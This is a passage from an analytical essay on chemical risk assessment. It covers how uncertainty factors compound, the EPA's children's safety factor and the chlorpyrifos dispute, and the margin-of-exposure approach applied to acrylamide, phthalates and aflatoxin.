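Reference doses are uneven in a different way. They become more cautious as assessors add factors, by an amount that nobody specifies, according to a presentation published by the Society for Risk Analysis (2020). Two chemicals with the same reference dose may pose quite different risks at that dose because one had four gaps in its data and the other had one.

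Nichols and Zeckhauser's main real example is a 1985 decision to reduce lead in petrol. Critics worried that removing lead would increase benzene, which causes cancer. EPA's benzene estimate extrapolated from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the ordinary concentration. Its lead estimate counted only effects that researchers had documented near existing exposures, and the figures for heart disease covered only white men aged 40 to 59. These differences clearly made benzene look worse relative to lead. But EPA still estimated that cutting lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year, against fewer than four cancers a year from benzene at service stations, and it went ahead with the reduction. The example shows that the estimates were uneven, but it doesn't show that the unevenness changed a decision.

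As a remedy, Nichols and Zeckhauser propose using the expected value, which is the average of the possible risks weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chemical's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000, about a fifth of the cautious estimate but nearly twice the most likely one. If people want more protection from cancer than from other causes of death, they would have policymakers openly give cancer deaths more weight instead of inflating the estimated number.

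### Finkel's reply

Finkel, then a researcher at the Washington research organisation Resources for the Future, accepts that uneven caution can spoil a ranking of risks, but he doubts that the assessments were as cautious as their critics claimed. Assessors often left out whole routes of exposure. People may inhale more of some tap-water chemicals in the shower than they swallow, and they may take in more dioxin from vegetables and milk than from the air.

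EPA also assumed in its cancer assessments that everyone was equally susceptible. Finkel's own preliminary study suggested that 5% of people might be about 25 times as susceptible as the average person, and 1% about 100 times. Even if laboratory rodents were more sensitive than 95% of people, the true risk for the most susceptible 1% could be at least four times the official figure.

Some supposedly cautious assumptions weren't cautious. Most experts thought that drawing a straight line from high doses down to low ones would overstate the risk. But for vinyl chloride, which causes liver cancer, a line drawn from the high-dose groups gave a risk estimate nine times lower than one drawn from the low-dose groups. An enzyme in the body converts vinyl chloride into a more harmful substance, and it becomes saturated at high doses, so beyond a certain point a larger dose adds little extra risk.

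These omissions are a good reason not to assume that removing cautious steps one by one makes the result more accurate. They are a weaker reason to defend the steps themselves, because an exaggerated exposure and a forgotten one cancel out only by luck. They also cancel differently for different chemicals, so Nichols and Zeckhauser's complaint about rankings still stands. Finkel himself finds it unsatisfying to reach a reasonable answer through errors in opposite directions.

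Finkel's other reply concerns the size of possible errors. A small chance of a very large risk can raise the expected risk well above the median, just as a few very high readings can raise an average. His shorter article, *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas, in 5,000 Pennsylvania homes. The average level was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about 20% of homes exceeded it. If three lognormal quantities could each be off by a factor of 100 in either direction, the mean of their product would be about four times its 95th percentile.

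This matters for Nichols and Zeckhauser because they want regulators to use the mean. They expected it to be lower than an upper-bound estimate, and it usually would be. For a lognormal quantity, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile only if the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median. Uncertainty that large would be unusual for a reference dose, but perhaps not for a cancer risk estimate, which Nichols and Zeckhauser report can change by a factor of hundreds or thousands depending on the dose–response model. In such cases the mean depends heavily on the far end of the distribution, where there are the fewest data. Using the mean would remove deliberate exaggeration, but two competent assessors could still disagree greatly about its value.

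### Caps and combined calculations

The simplest remedy for compounding is to cap the total. According to FEMA, EPA's combined factor goes up to 3,000, compared with the 10,000 that four factors of ten would give. This happens to be close to the 2,700 that Gaylor and Kodell would use to cover nearly 99% of chemicals with four gaps. Their equivalent for three gaps is 900, close to the usual 1,000. On their data, a cap of 3,000 makes limits with three and four gaps about equally cautious, but it doesn't change limits with one or two gaps, which are less cautious. The cap is also the same whether a chemical's four gaps are small or serious.

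EPA sometimes reduces the combined factor as well. For inhaled chemicals, it calculates the concentration that would give human tissue the same dose that the animal's tissue received. Assessors then replace the factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans with about 3, to cover the remaining differences in how the body responds.

A more thorough remedy is to replace the chain of factors with one uncertainty calculation. *A Probabilistic Framework for the Reference Dose (Probabilistic RfD)* (Swartout, Price and colleagues, 1998) treats each uncertainty factor as a distribution to find comparable upper bounds for different combinations of factors. The WHO method that Chiu and colleagues applied to 608 chemicals also combines distributions. The assessor chooses a percentile once, at the end, so a limit with four gaps in the evidence can be as cautious as a limit with one. Nuclear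 regulators have faced a similar choice between stacking pessimistic assumptions and accepting a realistic analysis with stated uncertainty. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* calls over-conservatism "relatively common".

A combined calculation doesn't always lead to a weaker limit. In 1987 EPA reduced its estimate of how strongly methylene chloride, a solvent, causes cancer by a factor of about 9. It relied on a model of how mice and people process the chemical. The model used best estimates for 46 biological quantities, such as blood flow and enzyme activity. Two government scientists later gave each quantity a plausible range. They drew a random value from every range, calculated the cancer potency, and repeated this 1,000 times. The 50th-highest result, which estimates the 95th percentile, was about 1.5 times EPA's original figure. To remain as cautious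 as a 95th percentile, EPA should have raised its estimate instead of lowering it.

These calculations need distributions that often don't exist. Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that at several important steps nobody can judge the probabilities objectively, so assessors would have to ask experts for subjective ones. Finkel, who also favours stating the uncertainty, warns that the analyses are expensive and that interested parties can manipulate them. Assessors can also miss dependence between the inputs, which would make the calculated upper bound too low. A route of exposure that nobody thought to include will be missing from all 1,000 runs, whereas the excess margin from multiplying several factors of ten might have covered it by accident.

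## When may evidence replace a default margin?

A regulator without enough data for a combined calculation still has to set a limit, and needs some margin in the meantime. A *default margin* applies automatically until specific evidence justifies another value. One example is the factor of ten for differences between animals and people. An assessor applies it to a new chemical without having to show that people are ten times as sensitive as rats, and changes it only if someone produces good enough data on that chemical.

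A default margin sets the burden of proof. Suppose a chemical has a limit of 0.05 mg per kilogram, and the evidence on whether children need more protection is inconclusive. If the default is an extra factor of ten, the limit falls to 0.005 mg per kilogram, and a manufacturer that wants the higher limit has to show that it is safe for children. If the default is no extra factor, the limit stays at 0.05 mg per kilogram until someone shows that children are more sensitive.

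### Penalty defaults

When a contract leaves something out, courts fill the gap with a default term. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that this should sometimes be a term the better-informed party would dislike, rather than the one most parties would have agreed to. They called such a term a *penalty default*. The better-informed party can escape it by negotiating a different term, but doing so reveals what that party knows.

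For example, suppose a miller sends a broken shaft away for repair, and his mill will stand idle until it comes back. The carrier doesn't know this. If carriers have to pay only for losses they could have foreseen, the miller bears the cost of a late delivery unless he tells the carrier that the mill is idle. Once the carrier knows, it can take more care or charge more.

A manufacturer is in a similar position to the miller, because it usually knows more about its chemical than a regulator does, or can find out more easily. Suppose an extra factor of ten would cost the company $20 million in lost sales, and a $2 million study has an even chance of getting the factor removed. The study would save the company $10 million on average, so the company has a good reason to pay for it. If the default were no extra factor, the same study could only lose the company money, since a good result would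 change nothing and a bad one would reduce sales.

A company has no incentive to run the study if it loses nothing by accepting the default. If people take in only 0.001 mg of the chemical, a limit of 0.005 mg restricts sales no more than a limit of 0.05 mg does. A company may also accept the lower limit because the study would cost more than the lost sales, or because it expects a bad result. The regulator sees only that no study has arrived, so it can't easily tell which reason applies. Contracts raise the same difficulty. A party may accept a bad term because it doesn't know the law or because negotiating would cost too much.

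### The extra factor for children

The best-known default of this kind is in American pesticide law. In 1993 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, published a report on children's vulnerability to pesticides, *Pesticides in the Diets of Infants and Children*. Naidenko (2020) writes in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* that the report laid the groundwork for the Food Quality Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1996.

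Under the Act, EPA may allow a pesticide residue on food only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure, including through drinking water and at home. For infants and children, EPA must apply "an additional tenfold margin of safety" to any harm that has a threshold dose. It may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for them. EPA's *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocation* (2024) describes the provision as a presumption in favour of the additional margin, and applies it to harm from exposure before birth as well as during childhood.

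The usual factors are ten for extrapolating from animals to people and ten for differences among people, so the extra factor of ten brings the total to 1,000. If 5 mg is a harmless dose in rats, dividing by 1,000 gives a limit of 0.005 mg. Evidence can also justify raising the extra factor above ten. Naidenko reports that EPA, in its 2002 policy on the factor, considered that some pesticides might need more than ten.

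Congress gave two reasons for the factor. A pesticide might harm the young before or after birth, and the data on exposure and toxicity might be incomplete. These concerns call for different evidence. A company can fill a gap in the data by doing the missing study, but a complete set of studies may show that young animals are more sensitive than adults, which would be a reason to keep all or part of the factor. Toxicologists already had factors for missing studies, so two factors could now cover the same gap in a pesticide's data.

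### How often EPA applied it

Naidenko, a scientist at the advocacy organisation Environmental Working Group, examined EPA documents from 2011 to 2019 on 59 pesticides. Twelve were organophosphates, a family of insecticides that act on the nervous system. The other 47 were the 12 that American farmers used most and 35 that government testers often found on fruit and vegetables. EPA didn't assess all 47 for every route of exposure, so the number of pesticides varies from row to row in her results for this group.

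| Route of exposure | Pesticides assessed | Extra factor above 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, short-term | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Food, long-term | 41 | 5 | 12% |
| Incidental swallowing | 27 | 4 | 15% |
| Skin | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| Inhalation | 27 | 11 | 41% |

For long-term exposure through food, only three of the 41 pesticides had the full factor of 10. Two had a factor of 3, and the other 36 had a factor of 1, meaning that EPA added no extra margin. Some of the documents were drafts or early plans, so these were not all final decisions.

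Earlier reviewers also found that EPA seldom used the tenfold factor. Consumers Union found that EPA had applied it in 13 of 82 decisions on organophosphates (16%) in the first five years after the Act. In 2006 the National Research Council reported that EPA had added no extra factor for 48 of 59 pesticides. EPA had used the full tenfold factor for five, all of which had caused severe harm to developing animals, such as multiple malformations or the death of the fetus. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the tenfold factor in 22% of decisions from 1996 to 2012. These reviewers counted different things, so their figures can't show a trend.

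Naidenko concludes that EPA missed an opportunity to protect children. The Regulatory Review's *EPA, Pesticides, and Children's Health* summarises a similar argument by Valerie Watnick and Sarah Beaumont that EPA has failed to safeguard children under the Act. The low shares alone don't prove this, because Congress told EPA to depart from the factor when it had reliable data. If companies had supplied good studies on young animals for most pesticides, a low share would be what Congress intended. One would need to know what data EPA had each time it removed the factor, but Naidenko mostly reports EPA's reasons for keeping it.

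Seven of the 47 pesticides received an extra factor for exposure through food. Five received it because EPA had no harmless dose to start from and had to use a harmful one, another because effects on the thyroid were uncertain, and the last because a study was missing. Toxicologists usually divide by an extra factor for a harmful starting dose or a missing study anyway, so in such cases the limit may be no lower than it would have been without the Act.

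The two kinds of protection are sometimes hard to separate. In tests of the herbicide glufosinate, even the lowest dose changed the brains of the animals' offspring. The factor of ten compensated for the lack of a known harmless dose, but the harm was to the young, which had been Congress's concern.

EPA sometimes reduced the factor in steps. For tebuconazole, a fungicide that caused malformations of the nervous system in animals, EPA scientists recommended a factor of 10 for short-term exposure in 1998. In 2008 the agency chose 3, citing an unpublished benchmark dose analysis, and it used 3 again in 2018. A benchmark dose can reasonably replace part of the factor for a missing NOAEL. But outsiders could not check the analysis, so they had no good way to judge whether 3 was large enough.

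EPA can also raise a limit without changing any factor, by basing it on a different study. It had long based its limit for the herbicide metolachlor on a 1989 dog study, where the harmless dose was 9.7 mg per kilogram a day. In 2019 it proposed using a 1981 rat study instead, where the harmless dose was 26 mg. The children's factor stayed at 1, but the limit would rise 2.7-fold. A default for the size of the divisor does little to prevent this, and Naidenko points out that EPA's own guidance on the Act emphasised using the most sensitive effect.

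For the organophosphates, by contrast, EPA reviewed the research on how they affect the developing brain in 2015 and decided to keep the factor of ten for infants, children, young people and women of childbearing age. Of the 12 organophosphates in Naidenko's sample, all except chlorpyrifos had the full ten in their latest assessments, compared with 16% of decisions in the first years after the Act. Here more evidence led EPA to apply the default more often, because the studies gave it new reasons for concern.

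### The chlorpyrifos dispute

American farmers have used chlorpyrifos against insects since 1965, on crops from soybeans to apples. It blocks acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need to work normally. In 2000 its manufacturers agreed to withdraw nearly all products for home use. In 2007 the Natural Resources Defense Council and Pesticide Action Network North America petitioned EPA to revoke every chlorpyrifos *tolerance*, the legal limit on how much residue may remain on a food. They argued that the tolerances were unsafe, partly because the chemical might harm children's developing brains.

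EPA decided in 2009 to deal with the petition as part of a wider review of chlorpyrifos. It had not given a full answer by August 2015, when the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered it to act. In 2016 EPA assessed chlorpyrifos with the extra factor of 10, as it did for other organophosphates. In 2017 it denied the petition and defended a factor of 1.

The agency relied on a study from Dow AgroSciences, which made chlorpyrifos. Researchers gave the chemical to young and adult rats for 11 days and measured how strongly it blocked the enzyme. For females, the benchmark dose was 0.80 mg per kilogram a day in pups and 1.0 mg in adults, so the pups were about 1.25 times as sensitive, far less than a factor of ten.

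Naidenko objects that the Dow rat study was unpublished, had not been peer reviewed and came from a company with an interest in the result. EPA considered it well designed and of high quality. A larger problem is that the study measured a different effect from the one that had led EPA to keep the tenfold factor. For acephate, another organophosphate, EPA kept the factor because it didn't know what dose would harm brain development in humans. The Dow study showed that the enzyme was about equally sensitive in pups and adults, but it couldn't show whether a child's brain would develop normally. A limit based on the enzyme would protect against both effects if chlorpyrifos always blocked the enzyme at lower doses than those that affect brain development, but the study did not test this. EPA itself wrote that the results supported a factor of 1 for the enzyme effect.

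After 2017 the argument was increasingly about which uses of chlorpyrifos to allow. The Act limits total exposure, so EPA can keep a large margin and still permit a pesticide if it cuts enough uses. In December 2020 EPA proposed to keep allowing chlorpyrifos on 11 crops, only in certain states.

In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit gave EPA 60 days to issue a final rule, without public comment or further fact-finding. EPA revoked all chlorpyrifos tolerances that August. The Fence Post's *EPA announces final rule to ban chlorpyrifos* reported that Bill Freese of the Center for Food Safety called the decision "long overdue", while Senator John Boozman and Representative Glenn Thompson complained that EPA had bypassed its own review process. The manufacturer Corteva had already announced it would stop making the chemical.

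One manufacturer and several growers' groups challenged the ban in another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, which struck it down in November 2023 and restored the tolerances. As EPA explains, the judges said the agency should have considered modifying the tolerances as well as revoking them all, since it had identified 11 crops as candidates for this in 2020. The court did not need to decide whether the right factor for children was 1 or 10.

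In December 2024, EPA (2024) proposed to revoke all the tolerances except those for the 11 crops. By then the manufacturers had voluntarily asked to cancel the other food uses. The 11 crops had accounted for about 55% of the chlorpyrifos farmers used between 2014 and 2018, but EPA estimated that total use could fall by 70% because the remaining uses are also limited to particular states. Earthjustice's *EPA Proposes Limited Ban on Chlorpyrifos Pesticide* criticised the agency for waiting until 2026 to address whether the 11 uses were safe. EPA's proposal did include a finding that the tolerances it meant to keep were safe, but the agency was also preparing a new assessment. It planned to include results from laboratory tests designed to detect harm to the developing nervous system, which is closer to the question the Dow study left open.

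EPA (2025) then announced it would reopen public comments on the proposal for 30 days, and still planned to issue an interim decision on the whole review in 2026. The review was continuing in July 2026, when 15 members of the House of Representatives urged the agency in a letter to protect the remaining uses (Office of Rep. Fischbach, 2026). They argued that EPA's own assessments support those uses and that the alternatives cost farmers more and control some pests less well.

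The dispute shows how one default can weaken another. Formally, the manufacturer had to justify a smaller margin for children, but existing tolerances stay in force until EPA changes them, so delay hurt the petitioners. Nineteen years after their petition, chlorpyrifos was still legal on some food crops, and its use on food had been illegal only between the 2021 ban and the 2023 ruling. A manufacturer that can keep selling its product during a review has less reason to provide new data quickly.

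### Replacing one part of a factor

Evidence can replace part of a factor. A *chemical-specific adjustment factor* is a measured value that replaces one of the IPCS components. The two components for the step from animals to people are 4.0 and 2.5, and the two for differences among people are 3.16 each.

To replace the 4.0, which covers how the body handles the chemical, researchers must first find out whether the chemical itself or a substance the body makes from it causes the harm. They then give rats and people the same small dose per kilogram and compare how much of the harmful substance reaches the blood and how long it stays there. If people's exposure is twice that of the rats, the assessor replaces the 4.0 with 2.

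The same measurements in a larger group of people can replace one of the 3.16s. The assessor has to choose whom to protect, for example everyone up to the 95th percentile of exposure in the blood. If the person at that percentile has 1.8 times the exposure of a typical person, 1.8 replaces 3.16. Nobody has measured how the two species or different people *respond* to the chemical, so those defaults remain. The total is

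2 × 2.5 × 1.8 × 3.16 ≈ 28

instead of 100, and a harmless dose of 5 mg in rats gives a limit of about 0.18 mg instead of 0.05.

This number still depends on the assessor's judgement. If differences among people are lognormal and the assessor chooses the 99th percentile instead, 1.8 becomes about 2.3 and the total rises to 36. The volunteers were healthy adults, who may not represent newborns or people with unusual enzymes. The method can also produce a larger factor than the default. If people had eight times the rats' exposure and the assessor kept the other defaults, the total would be about 200.

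EPA did something similar for pyrethroids, a large family of insecticides. It had used an extra factor of 3 for young children because their bodies might handle these chemicals differently from adults'. EPA's *2019 Evaluation of the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids* says that, after a comprehensive review of new data, the agency concluded that a factor of 1 would be protective. This case is more straightforward than chlorpyrifos because the default covered one named difference between adults and children, and EPA says it had new evidence on that difference.

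Replacing one default factor can make a limit less safe, even if the new value is accurate. The chemical from the previous section needs a factor of 12 for the step from animals to people and 8 for a short study, or 96 in total. Two default factors of 10 give 100, which is just enough. If a company runs a longer study and shows that the second factor should be 8, the total falls to 80, which is too low because the excess in the second factor no longer makes up for the shortfall in the first.

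A company has a reason to measure the components of an uncertainty factor that it expects to be smaller than the default, and to leave the others alone. Over many chemicals, companies would therefore tend to correct defaults that are too large and keep those that are too small. A regulator could reduce this bias by requiring measurements of every component for which a study is practical.

### How good should the evidence be?

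If a default is just a best guess, it seems reasonable to replace it as soon as another value looks more likely to be right. But defaults are often meant to be cautious, and replacing a cautious default should require stronger evidence. Suppose a study suggests a 60% chance that the right factor for children is 1 and a 40% chance that it is 10. A regulator who adopts 1 because it is more likely accepts a 40% chance of leaving children with a tenth of the protection they need. Congress set a stricter standard by requiring reliable data showing that the new margin *will be safe*.

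At the other extreme, a regulator could refuse to change a default until nobody doubts the new value. No realistic study result would then change the limit, so companies would have little reason to do studies. Farmers might also lose a useful chemical, or switch to a worse one that met its own limit.

A more workable rule is that the replacement should be about as cautious as the default. EPA fell short of this in the earlier case of methylene chloride. Its new model was probably more realistic than its usual calculation, but it relied on best estimates and left out their uncertainty. The better science justified changing the estimate, but it did not justify dropping the caution built into the usual calculation.

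The new evidence also has to concern the harm that the default was covering. By this test the pyrethroid data look stronger than the chlorpyrifos study, which examined enzymes rather than brain development, though neither decision can be checked from the size of the factor alone. A study can be well designed and correct without justifying a reduction in a margin that existed for another reason. Publishing the chlorpyrifos study would let outside scientists look for errors, but it wouldn't change which effects the study examined.

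Replacing the default factor takes stronger evidence for some chemicals than for others. If a pesticide has caused only mild, reversible effects in many studies of young animals, a regulator might accept a smaller factor on moderately good evidence. If the pesticide may permanently affect children's brains, the regulator might want stronger evidence. The law uses the same phrase, "reliable data", for both cases, so EPA has a good deal of freedom in practice. A new administration can therefore reach a different decision even if the default stays the same.

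### Does the default produce data or requests for exemptions?

Some evidence suggests that the children's factor has led to research. Dow's experiment compared young and adult animals directly, which is the kind of study one would expect from a company trying to avoid an extra factor. For the pyrethroids, National Law Review's *EPA Reevaluates and Reduces the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids* reports that EPA relied on updated literature and on data from the CAPHRA research programme. Neither case proves that the default prompted the work, since companies and scientists may have had other reasons for it, including EPA's ordinary testing requirements.

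In other cases the factor has stayed in place for years without prompting anyone to produce the missing data. EPA gave the fungicide thiophanate-methyl a factor of 3 in 2005 because its toxicity data were incomplete. In a 2014 assessment it kept the factor for long-term exposure through food because it still had no study of the developing thyroid. The manufacturer may have found it cheaper to accept the factor than to do the study. EPA had also not required a separate study of harm to the developing nervous system, so it was relying on the default where ordering a study might have worked better.

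Companies can also respond to a strict limit by giving up uses of the chemical. The chlorpyrifos manufacturers did this for most home products in 2000 and for most crops after the 2023 ruling. This reduces exposure, which may be all that a regulator wants. But it doesn't produce information about how dangerous the chemical is, which would still be useful for the remaining crops and for countries that continue to use it.

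Delay weakens the incentive further. A penalty default works badly when the penalty comes only at the end of a review that missing data can prolong. EPA has to review every registered pesticide every 15 years, and the deadline for about 800 cases was 1 October 2026. National Law Review's *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision* reports that the agency had finished few of them and would need another extension. A draft farm bill would move the deadline to 2031. EPA attributes the delays partly to its budget, its staffing and the complexity of the science, and partly to late data from the companies.

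Nobody seems to have counted how often companies responded to the children's factor with a new study and how often they only argued that it was unnecessary. Naidenko's figures can't settle this, because a factor of 1 could result from either. A useful test would compare the studies of young animals that companies submitted before and after 1996, separating those EPA ordered from those companies chose to do. It would also check whether companies did more studies when the extra factor would have cost them sales. If they did just as many when sales weren't at risk, the default probably wasn't the reason for the studies.

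The conditions for a penalty default suggest how a regulator could strengthen it. The larger factor could apply from the start of a review instead of the end, so that a company would gain by sending data early. The regulator could say in advance which study would justify which reduction. It could also require companies to register studies before starting them, so that they couldn't withhold unfavorable results. Without registration, companies will mainly submit favorable results, since those are the ones that reduce the factor.

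## Can a regulator report a margin instead of declaring a safe level?

A regulator can also leave out the divisor and simply report how far people's exposure is from the dose in the study. This distance is the *margin of exposure*, which Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025), in *Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach*, define as a ratio:

margin of exposure = point of departure / estimated exposure

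If the harmless dose in rats is 5 mg per kilogram and people take in 0.02 mg, the margin is 250. A regulator using a reference dose would divide the 5 by 100 and find that people's intake is below the limit of 0.05 mg. If the regulator requires a margin of 100, the two methods always agree, because exposure is below the limit exactly when the margin is above 100. But the limit gives only a yes or a no. People who take in 0.049 mg and people who take in 0.0005 mg both pass, although their margins are 102 and 10,000.

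### Chemicals with no known harmless dose

A reference dose makes sense only if some dose is harmless. Toxicologists generally don't assume this for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, since even a small dose might have an effect. Until 2005, European risk assessors advised keeping exposure to such chemicals in food "as low as reasonably achievable". The European Food Safety Authority's *Explanatory Note of the Opinion on a Harmonised Approach* (2005) explains that this advice took no account of how potent a chemical was or how much of it people ate. By then laboratories could detect less than a trillionth of a gram, and the advice gave officials no way to decide which of the many findings to deal with first.

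The margin of exposure compares people's intake with a dose near the range that researchers tested, so the assessor doesn't have to extend the dose–response curve down to the doses people receive. Extending the curve would allow the assessor to calculate a risk, but the result depends heavily on the curve chosen.

That dose is usually a benchmark dose from a fitted curve. For cancer, assessors normally use the dose that causes tumours in 10% of the animals that would otherwise have had none. If 5% of untreated mice get tumours, the benchmark dose raises this to 14.5%. A much smaller effect would be hard to detect, since 1% of a group of 50 mice is less than one animal.

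The estimate is uncertain, so EFSA starts from the lower end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval, called the BMDL10. Poor data widen the interval, which lowers the BMDL10 and shrinks the margin.

### Where the 10,000 comes from

In 2005 EFSA's Scientific Committee concluded that a margin of 10,000 or more, based on a BMDL10 from animals, would generally be of low concern. Bennekou and colleagues, writing for the same committee, explain the number as 100 times 100. The first 100 is the usual allowance for differences between animals and people and among people. The second allows for differences in how well people's cells repair DNA and control their own division, and for the fact that the BMDL10 may have given tumours to a tenth of the animals. They also list the unknown shape of the dose-response curve at lower doses as an uncertainty, but they don't assign any part of the 10,000 to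 it.

If the data are too poor for a benchmark dose, assessors can start from the dose that gives tumours to 25% of animals. According to BfR's *Risk assessment of genotoxic and carcinogenic substances to be harmonised*, a comment by Germany's risk assessment institute, EFSA's 2005 draft then added a factor of 2.5, raising the required margin to 25,000. This factor is presumably the ratio of 25% to 10%, which would be right if tumour incidence increased linearly with dose.

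If we again assume that the extra risk rises in a straight line from zero to 10% at the BMDL10, a margin of 10,000 corresponds to a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100,000, before any allowance for people being more sensitive than the animals. The real risk could be much lower if the curve is flatter at low doses. Bennekou and colleagues warn that the margin does not directly equate to risk. They give no measurements to support the second 100, which, like Lehman and Fitzhugh's original factor, is a round number backed by plausible reasons.

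EFSA did not present a margin of 10,000 as a safe level. Its committee left the final judgement to risk managers, the officials who decide what to do about a chemical, and said they could still reduce exposure when the margin was above 10,000. It also held that, in principle, nobody should deliberately add a DNA-damaging carcinogen to food, so the margin was mainly for substances already present.

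### The margins for acrylamide

Acrylamide, one of these substances, forms when people fry, bake or roast starchy foods above about 120 °C, and it is present in chips, crisps, bread and coffee. EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on acrylamide in food* (2015) based its margins for cancer on a two-year study of male mice given acrylamide. Some developed tumours in the Harderian gland, which people don't have. EFSA still used these tumours because the gland is especially sensitive to chemicals of this kind. The best estimate of the benchmark dose was 0.37 mg per kilogram a day, and the BMDL10 was 0.17 mg, or 170 µg.

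EFSA then estimated intake from dietary surveys and 43,419 measurements of acrylamide in food. Depending on the survey and the age group, average intake was between 0.4 and 1.9 µg per kilogram of body weight a day, so the margin was between 170 / 0.4 = 425 and 170 / 1.9 = 89. At the 95th percentile, intake was between 0.6 and 3.4 µg, so the margin was between 283 and 50.

| Age group | Margin at average intake | Margin at high intake |
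|---|---|---|
| Toddlers | 89–189 | 50–121 |
| Other children | 106–189 | 53–121 |
| Adolescents | 189–425 | 85–189 |
| Adults | 283–425 | 131–213 |
| Very elderly | 340–425 | 170–283 |

All of these margins are far below 10,000, and EFSA concluded that they indicated a concern. The conclusion doesn't depend on the mouse gland tumours, because even the least sensitive tumours in EFSA's analysis, with a BMDL10 of 1.56 mg, give a margin of only 3,900 at the lowest average intake. EFSA also considered that mice convert more of their acrylamide into the substance that damages DNA than people do. This could justify dropping the factor of 4 for how the body handles a chemical, which would reduce the required margin to 2,500, still well above 425.

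The evidence from people is much less worrying. Two studies of workers exposed to acrylamide found no increase in cancer, and studies of diet gave inconsistent results. These findings don't necessarily contradict the animal data. If risk falls in proportion to dose below the BMDL10, a margin of 300 corresponds to a lifetime risk of about 1 in 3,000. *Classical and New Approaches to Health Risk Assessment of Acrylamide* uses both methods to assess potato chips. Its cancer risk figure of 0.5 per mg per kilogram a day would put the lifetime risk at about 1 in 3,500. An effect that small would be hard to detect in dietary studies, particularly since EFSA thinks their questionnaires measure acrylamide intake poorly.

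Acrylamide also damages nerves, and for this effect EFSA required a much smaller margin. It normally accepts a margin of 100 for effects other than DNA damage. Models of how the body processes acrylamide suggested that rats need about five times the human dose to have the same amount in their blood, so EFSA replaced the standard factor of 4 for this difference with 5, which raised the required margin to 125. The BMDL10 for nerve damage in rats was 0.43 mg, which gave toddlers with a high intake a margin of 126.

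If EFSA had set a limit instead, it would have been 0.43 / 125 mg, or 3.44 µg, and the toddlers' intake of 3.4 µg would have passed. Using the margin, EFSA found no health concern but noted that the toddlers were close to one. A margin also means little by itself, because for the same chemical EFSA accepted a margin of 126 for nerve damage but was concerned about one of 425 for cancer.

### Required margins in American chemical assessments

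The US Toxic Substances Control Act requires EPA to determine whether a chemical presents an "unreasonable risk" in the ways that people use it. EPA must do this without considering costs (EPA, 2026). It can't make that determination from a margin of exposure alone, so it compares the margin with a "benchmark margin of exposure", which it sets by multiplying uncertainty factors. This benchmark is a required margin, unrelated to the benchmark dose despite the similar name.

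EPA's *Technical Support Document for the Cumulative Risk Analysis* (2025) reports a margin instead of a safe level for phthalates, which manufacturers add to plastics to make them flexible. When pregnant rats swallow dibutyl phthalate (DBP), their male fetuses' testes contain less testosterone. EPA combined eight studies and estimated that the dose causing a 5% reduction was at least 9 mg per kilogram a day. It then scaled this for body size to get 2.1 mg per kilogram a day for a person.

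After this scaling, EPA reduced the factor for animals from 10 to 3, as it does for inhaled chemicals. It kept the factor of 10 for differences among people, so the required margin was 30. A woman who takes in 0.05 mg per kilogram a day has a margin of 42, which is enough, but a woman who takes in 0.1 mg has a margin of only 21. A reference dose of 0.07 mg (2.1 / 30) would sort the two women the same way.

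EPA considered reducing the factor from 3 to 1, which would have lowered the required margin to 10 and let the second woman pass. Experiments on donated human fetal tissue suggested that people are less sensitive than rats. But the samples were small, and most of the tissue came from fetuses past the critical period, which in people is weeks 8 to 14, so EPA kept the factor at 3. EPA would have faced the same decision about replacing a default if it had set a reference dose.

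Margins make it easy to combine chemicals that cause the same harm. EPA converts each phthalate into an equivalent amount of DBP. For example, it counts 1 mg of dicyclohexyl phthalate (DCHP) as 1.66 mg of DBP. Suppose a woman takes in 0.04 mg of each per kilogram of body weight. Her margin is about 53 for DBP and 32 for DCHP, so each chemical passes separately. Together they are equivalent to 0.106 mg of DBP per kilogram, and the margin falls to 20. EFSA gets the same result by adding the reciprocals of the separate margins and taking the reciprocal of the sum. Neither method covers chemicals that make each other more harmful.

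EPA finished its evaluations of five phthalates in December 2025. JD Supra's *EPA Completes Risk Evaluation for Five Phthalates* reports that ten uses of the phthalate DEHP, five of DBP and two of DCHP contributed to an unreasonable risk to workers. The law requires EPA to act on these findings, so EPA classified each use as either contributing to unreasonable risk or not, whatever its margin.

When the required margin is fixed, people who dislike the result can still argue about the starting dose, or point of departure. UCSF PRHE, the university programme that wants a larger factor for differences among people, complained that EPA's draft evaluation of DBP had not applied benchmark dose modelling to 11 relevant studies. EPA (2025) itself proposed a new starting dose for inhaled formaldehyde in a December notice. This changed the margins, but EPA still considered the risk unreasonable.

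### Ranking chemicals and deciding how much is enough

The clearest gain from reporting margins is that officials can rank chemicals. Aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould that grows on crops, has a BMDL10 of 0.4 µg per kilogram of body weight a day for liver cancer in rats, according to *The Aflatoxin M1 Content of Cow Milk in Cyprus*. Acrylamide's is 170 µg. If people took in 0.002 µg of aflatoxin and 0.5 µg of acrylamide per kilogram a day, the margins would be 200 and 340, so aflatoxin would deserve attention first even though people ate 250 times less of it. Officials could not get this ranking from advice to keep both as low as reasonably achievable.

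Such a ranking is only as reliable as the starting doses. For acrylamide, EFSA based the starting dose on the most sensitive tumour, which occurs in an organ that people lack. Using breast tumours in rats instead would raise the margin from 340 to 600. Nichols and Zeckhauser's complaint about uneven caution therefore applies to margins too, although a reader can redo the calculation with another starting dose.

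Margins also show progress that a limit would hide. Manufacturers' tests found that average acrylamide in potato crisps fell from 763 µg per kilogram in 2002 to 358 in 2011. For someone who got all their acrylamide from crisps, the margin would have roughly doubled, but it would have failed a required margin of 10,000 in both years.

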